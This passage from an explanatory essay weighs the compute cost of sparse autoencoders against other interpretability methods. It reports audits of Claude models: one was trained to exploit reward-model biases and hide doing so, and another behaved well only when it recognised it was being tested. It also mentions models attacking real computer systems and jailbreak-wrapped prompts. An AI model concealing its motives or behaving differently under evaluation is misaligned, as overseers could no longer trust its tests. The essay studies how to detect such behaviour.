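If β is smaller than α, the manifold's latents multiply faster than the features found, and the number of features found grows only as:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, finding ten times as many features takes about 16 times as many latents. In one simulation, a single manifold used so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

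Nobody has measured α or β for a language model, so it is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues also found that when points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in direction, the loss levelled off after relatively few latents. If real manifolds are like that, they won't use many of an SAE's latents.

Anthropic's frequency rule doesn't settle the matter either. In this model, the cut-off frequency falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when manifolds cause no problems and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when they do. A cut-off near $1/N$ therefore shows only that the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is close to zero.

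Reconstruction error gives another reason for doubt. With 32 active latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries predicts an error of about 0.30 at 16.8 million latents, 0.25 at a billion and 0.22 at a trillion. Adding more latents cannot bring the error below 0.20, and allowing 256 active latents lowers that floor only to about 0.17. These figures extend the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, but they suggest that a dictionary trained with hundreds of times as much compute would still fail to reconstruct about a quarter of the variance.

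The fitted floor can't hold at every dictionary width. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much the missing part matters by running GPT-4 with its residual stream at one layer replaced by their largest dictionary's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero, which damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

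The 10% result shows that the dictionary loses information GPT-4 uses, but it doesn't show what kind. Some of the loss may come from rare features that have no latent, which adding latents could fix. Some may also come from inaccurate reconstruction of common features, which extra latents might do little to improve.

### Do different dictionaries agree?

If there were one correct list of features, good dictionaries for the same layer should largely agree. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the safety-relevant latents Anthropic published from its narrowest and widest dictionaries. Of the 22 from the narrowest, only 7 had a rough match in the widest. For instance, biological weapons appeared in both lists, but phishing and betrayal had no match.

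This is weak evidence of disagreement, because a latent could exist without appearing in Anthropic's published list. One reader was 80% confident that searching the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing latents.

Choi and colleagues tested agreement more directly by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They also used artificial data whose true features they knew. When the data contained 3,072 equally common features, the directions TopK SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 features, the similarity fell to 0.18, so making the dictionary wide enough for all the features did not ensure that training found them.

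Their own method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. It searches for the best combination of latents over 30 rounds of optimisation, rather than passing a vector through the encoder once, and then adjusts their strengths. On four small language and vision models, matched latents from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six existing types of SAE. In the artificial tests, agreement between runs was strongly correlated with recovery of the true features, but it doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own features.

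Training for this improvement took about 12 times as many FLOP per token as a standard SAE with dense operations. If that ratio held for a billion latents in each of 100 layers, the total would be at least 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thousands of times GPT-4's training compute. Choi and colleagues tested no dictionary wider than 12,288 latents, so the benefit and the extra compute are both unknown near that scale.

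## Does safety work need every feature, and is cost why laboratories moved on?

Most safety work doesn't need a complete dictionary. The exception is ruling out a danger that nobody has thought of, which was the original purpose of listing every feature. Cost wasn't the main reason laboratories turned away from SAEs. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in 2025 because simpler methods kept beating SAEs, and Anthropic put urgent safety problems first among its reasons for changing priorities in 2026.

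### Spreading the cost or narrowing the subject

Templeton and colleagues answered complaints about the compute that dictionaries need by comparing them with linear probes, the usual way to detect a property in a model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples, and each new property needs new examples. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then supplies millions of latents. A researcher can often find the relevant one with a few well-chosen prompts. The dictionary may also contain latents that nobody would have thought to look for.

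The reply works best for properties a developer already has in mind. With the illustrative figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, watching one chosen latent takes about 20,000 FLOP per token, the same as a probe. Someone looking for unforeseen dangers has to watch all 16.8 million latents, which takes about 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, as much as running a 170-billion-parameter model over the text.

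Dictionaries wide enough for complete coverage would take the same compute to train whether they were used in one audit or a thousand. If the developer trains a smaller dictionary instead, any feature without a latent will be missing from every audit.

Another reply is to train an SAE on a single subject, such as biology. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text might appear once in 10,000 tokens of specialist text. If Anthropic's frequency rule depends on the SAE's own training data, tens of thousands of live latents might be enough to find that concept, instead of a billion. The coverage experiment couldn't establish whether the rule does depend on that data.

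But someone has to choose the subject, and an Anthropic test shows how much that choice matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately hidden motive. The model's training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to work out why the model behaved oddly.

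In earlier experiments, agents succeeded when their SAE's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their SAE only on general text. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help the agents. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't know in advance which subject to train the SAE on. A developer could include all of the model's own training data, but then the SAE would again have to cover everything.

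### How much do the gaps matter?

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, is willing to accept gaps in which concepts are identified. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda thinks picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help developers muddle through, provided other techniques fill in the rest.

The two 90% figures have different consequences. If a detector misses a concept one time in ten, and the misses are independent, it will miss the concept three times in a row only once in a thousand. Repeated checks don't help with a concept that has no latent. SAEs tend to learn common concepts first, so the missing tenth would be mostly rare ones, and could easily include an unforeseen danger.

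For other purposes, a partial dictionary may be enough. A researcher investigating a strange answer needs a clue that other tests can confirm, and a developer monitoring for a known danger needs a reliable detector for that danger. Experiments can determine whether current SAEs are good enough even for these jobs.

### DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to answer this question in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, using the model's activations at layer 20.

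They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training, so a detector that had only learned what the training prompts looked like would do badly.

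Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage here. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every number in the residual stream. The results went the other way:

- Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples.
- Single latents couldn't fit even the training data.
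- Classifiers using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had been trained on ordinary text but no real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone did about as well. This was a fair test of the subject-specific approach, since the researchers knew which kind of text mattered.

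Linear probes also did significantly worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations. So part of the problem was that the SAE had lost relevant information, which a better way of choosing latents could not have recovered.

SAEs did help in one respect, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the main comparison. They noted that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting. They also thought they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

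### Why the team cut back

Smith and colleagues said that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found similar weaknesses in SAEs used for probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Most of the successes that included a fair comparison with simpler methods were in narrow or contrived settings. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

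The post mentions cost only in a suggestion for future work. Smith and colleagues wrote that if researchers no longer expect SAEs to find a model's true concepts, it may be worth giving up some quality to reduce the "major up front cost of SAE training". SAEs would have performed worse than the linear probe even if they had cost nothing to train, so the decision is weak evidence for the cost argument.

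Compute matters more once a method that needs less of it also performs better. If the training prompts averaged 200 tokens, running Gemma 2 9B over all of them would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and fitting a probe would add very little. Training one 131,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary took about 3,000 times as much, not counting the compute for running the model itself. The dictionary would save compute only if a developer were interested in thousands of properties, although labelling examples for thousands of probes would take a lot of human work.

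In the comments, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't really test SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary, with no features missing, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and the negative result counts against interpretability in general. Marks also saw little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task in the first place.

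A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many results, and that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. A narrow loss to probes would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is strongest against the comparison between a few latents and a full probe. It is weaker against the finding that probes did worse on the SAE's reconstruction, because a complete dictionary would have kept that information.

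Marks accepted that people who had hoped to list every feature should now be much less hopeful about SAEs, but had never thought that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough version. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to supervising a model's thinking when no available data isolates the part that matters. For example, a model might give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the user believes. When the user is right, the two answers are the same, so those examples can't train a probe to tell which one the model is giving. An interpretability tool might be able to tell without a complete list of features.

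The DeepMind team still saw a use for SAEs in exploration, where a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. It said it might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the method's main flaws.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying the simplest methods first. Their reasons were that progress in ambitious interpretability had been disappointing, that most existing techniques worked poorly on long reasoning and agents, and that newer models offered more realistic behaviour to study.

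They regretted judging their 2024 SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few latents, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. They had reduced SAE research because it didn't seem "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". They were judging value for effort, and didn't give the compute needed to train SAEs as a reason. The closest they came to the coverage problem was noting that dictionaries still had significant reconstruction error, which showed no sign of going away.

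Their leading example was an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to weaken its awareness of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to find the problem.

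Anthropic announced its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reasons are practical. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems.

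Lindsey added that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving easier. None of these reasons is directly about compute, although the compute needed for complete coverage could be part of the difficulty. The methods Anthropic now prefers can also take far more compute to run than an SAE, which suggests that saving compute was not the main aim.

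### Putting activations into words

One such method is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses a written description in place of a list of latents. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in words. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

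This avoids the width problem because no feature needs its own latent. The verbalizer starts with the concepts the original model already has and can combine words to describe new ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the hidden-motive test, agents with this tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had caused it. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool's training text didn't contain the invented documents, but the copied model had already learned from them.

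Training a natural language autoencoder isn't especially compute-intensive by the standards of large dictionaries. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated 3,844 chip-hours for a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, though that covers every layer and the autoencoder covers only one. Repeating the reinforcement learning for 60 layers would take about 35,000 chip-hours, plus the initial training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a smaller training run for Qwen3-8B, with 500 steps and a batch size of 256. That run used at most 128,000 activations, compared with 8 billion for a typical Gemma Scope dictionary.

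Using the tool is the part that takes the most compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token in a transcript takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the model over it. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that is about 600 times the compute needed to run the 16.8-million-latent SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a model this way throughout its training.

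The descriptions also can't prove that a danger is absent. The tools in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, and they often invented details about the text. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training one tool on implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal version, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the hidden-motive test, success depended on the layer. Tools trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

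Anthropic is also developing the Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations that takes much less compute. It estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the model's later output and translates those activations into likely words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version that still needs only one linear map per layer. The method needs neither a wide dictionary nor hundreds of generated tokens, but it outputs a set of individual words, which may poorly describe a complicated or unfamiliar idea.

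### Reading neurons directly

A more radical possibility is that researchers never needed dictionaries. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that neurons in modern models are mostly understandable as they are, which contradicts much of the case for superposition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

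Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories instead of combining unrelated concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

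A neuron pole is a neuron's activity in one direction, positive or negative. Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent exceptions had simple explanations. For example, one neuron that responded to the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

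Neurons come with the model, so they need no extra training. Most of the compute would go to explaining them, and Qwen3-32B has only about 1.6 million in its MLP blocks, far fewer than a billion latents. However, Cammarata's estimates are preliminary and depend on how much weight to give a neuron's weaker activity. If 2% to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, that is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. A rare concept might also be only a small part of what a broad neuron responds to, so understanding what the neuron mainly responds to would not be enough to find it.

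### Models that are sparse from the start

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE study, has continued to defend the goal of full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Gao published days after DeepMind's change of direction, argues that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is really happening. It cites recent work on finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe what a model computes.

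Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small transformer language models in which most of the weights, the learned connection strengths, are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so researchers can trace a computation from one neuron to the next without first training a dictionary.

The approach shifts the compute burden from analysing a model to building it. Setting most of the weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable, so the developer needs a larger one to get the same performance. Current chips are also much better at dense arithmetic than at skipping scattered zeros. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they saw no sign of such methods becoming efficient enough for frontier models. Compute is therefore an explicit objection to this approach, and a developer would need the extra compute again for every model it trained.
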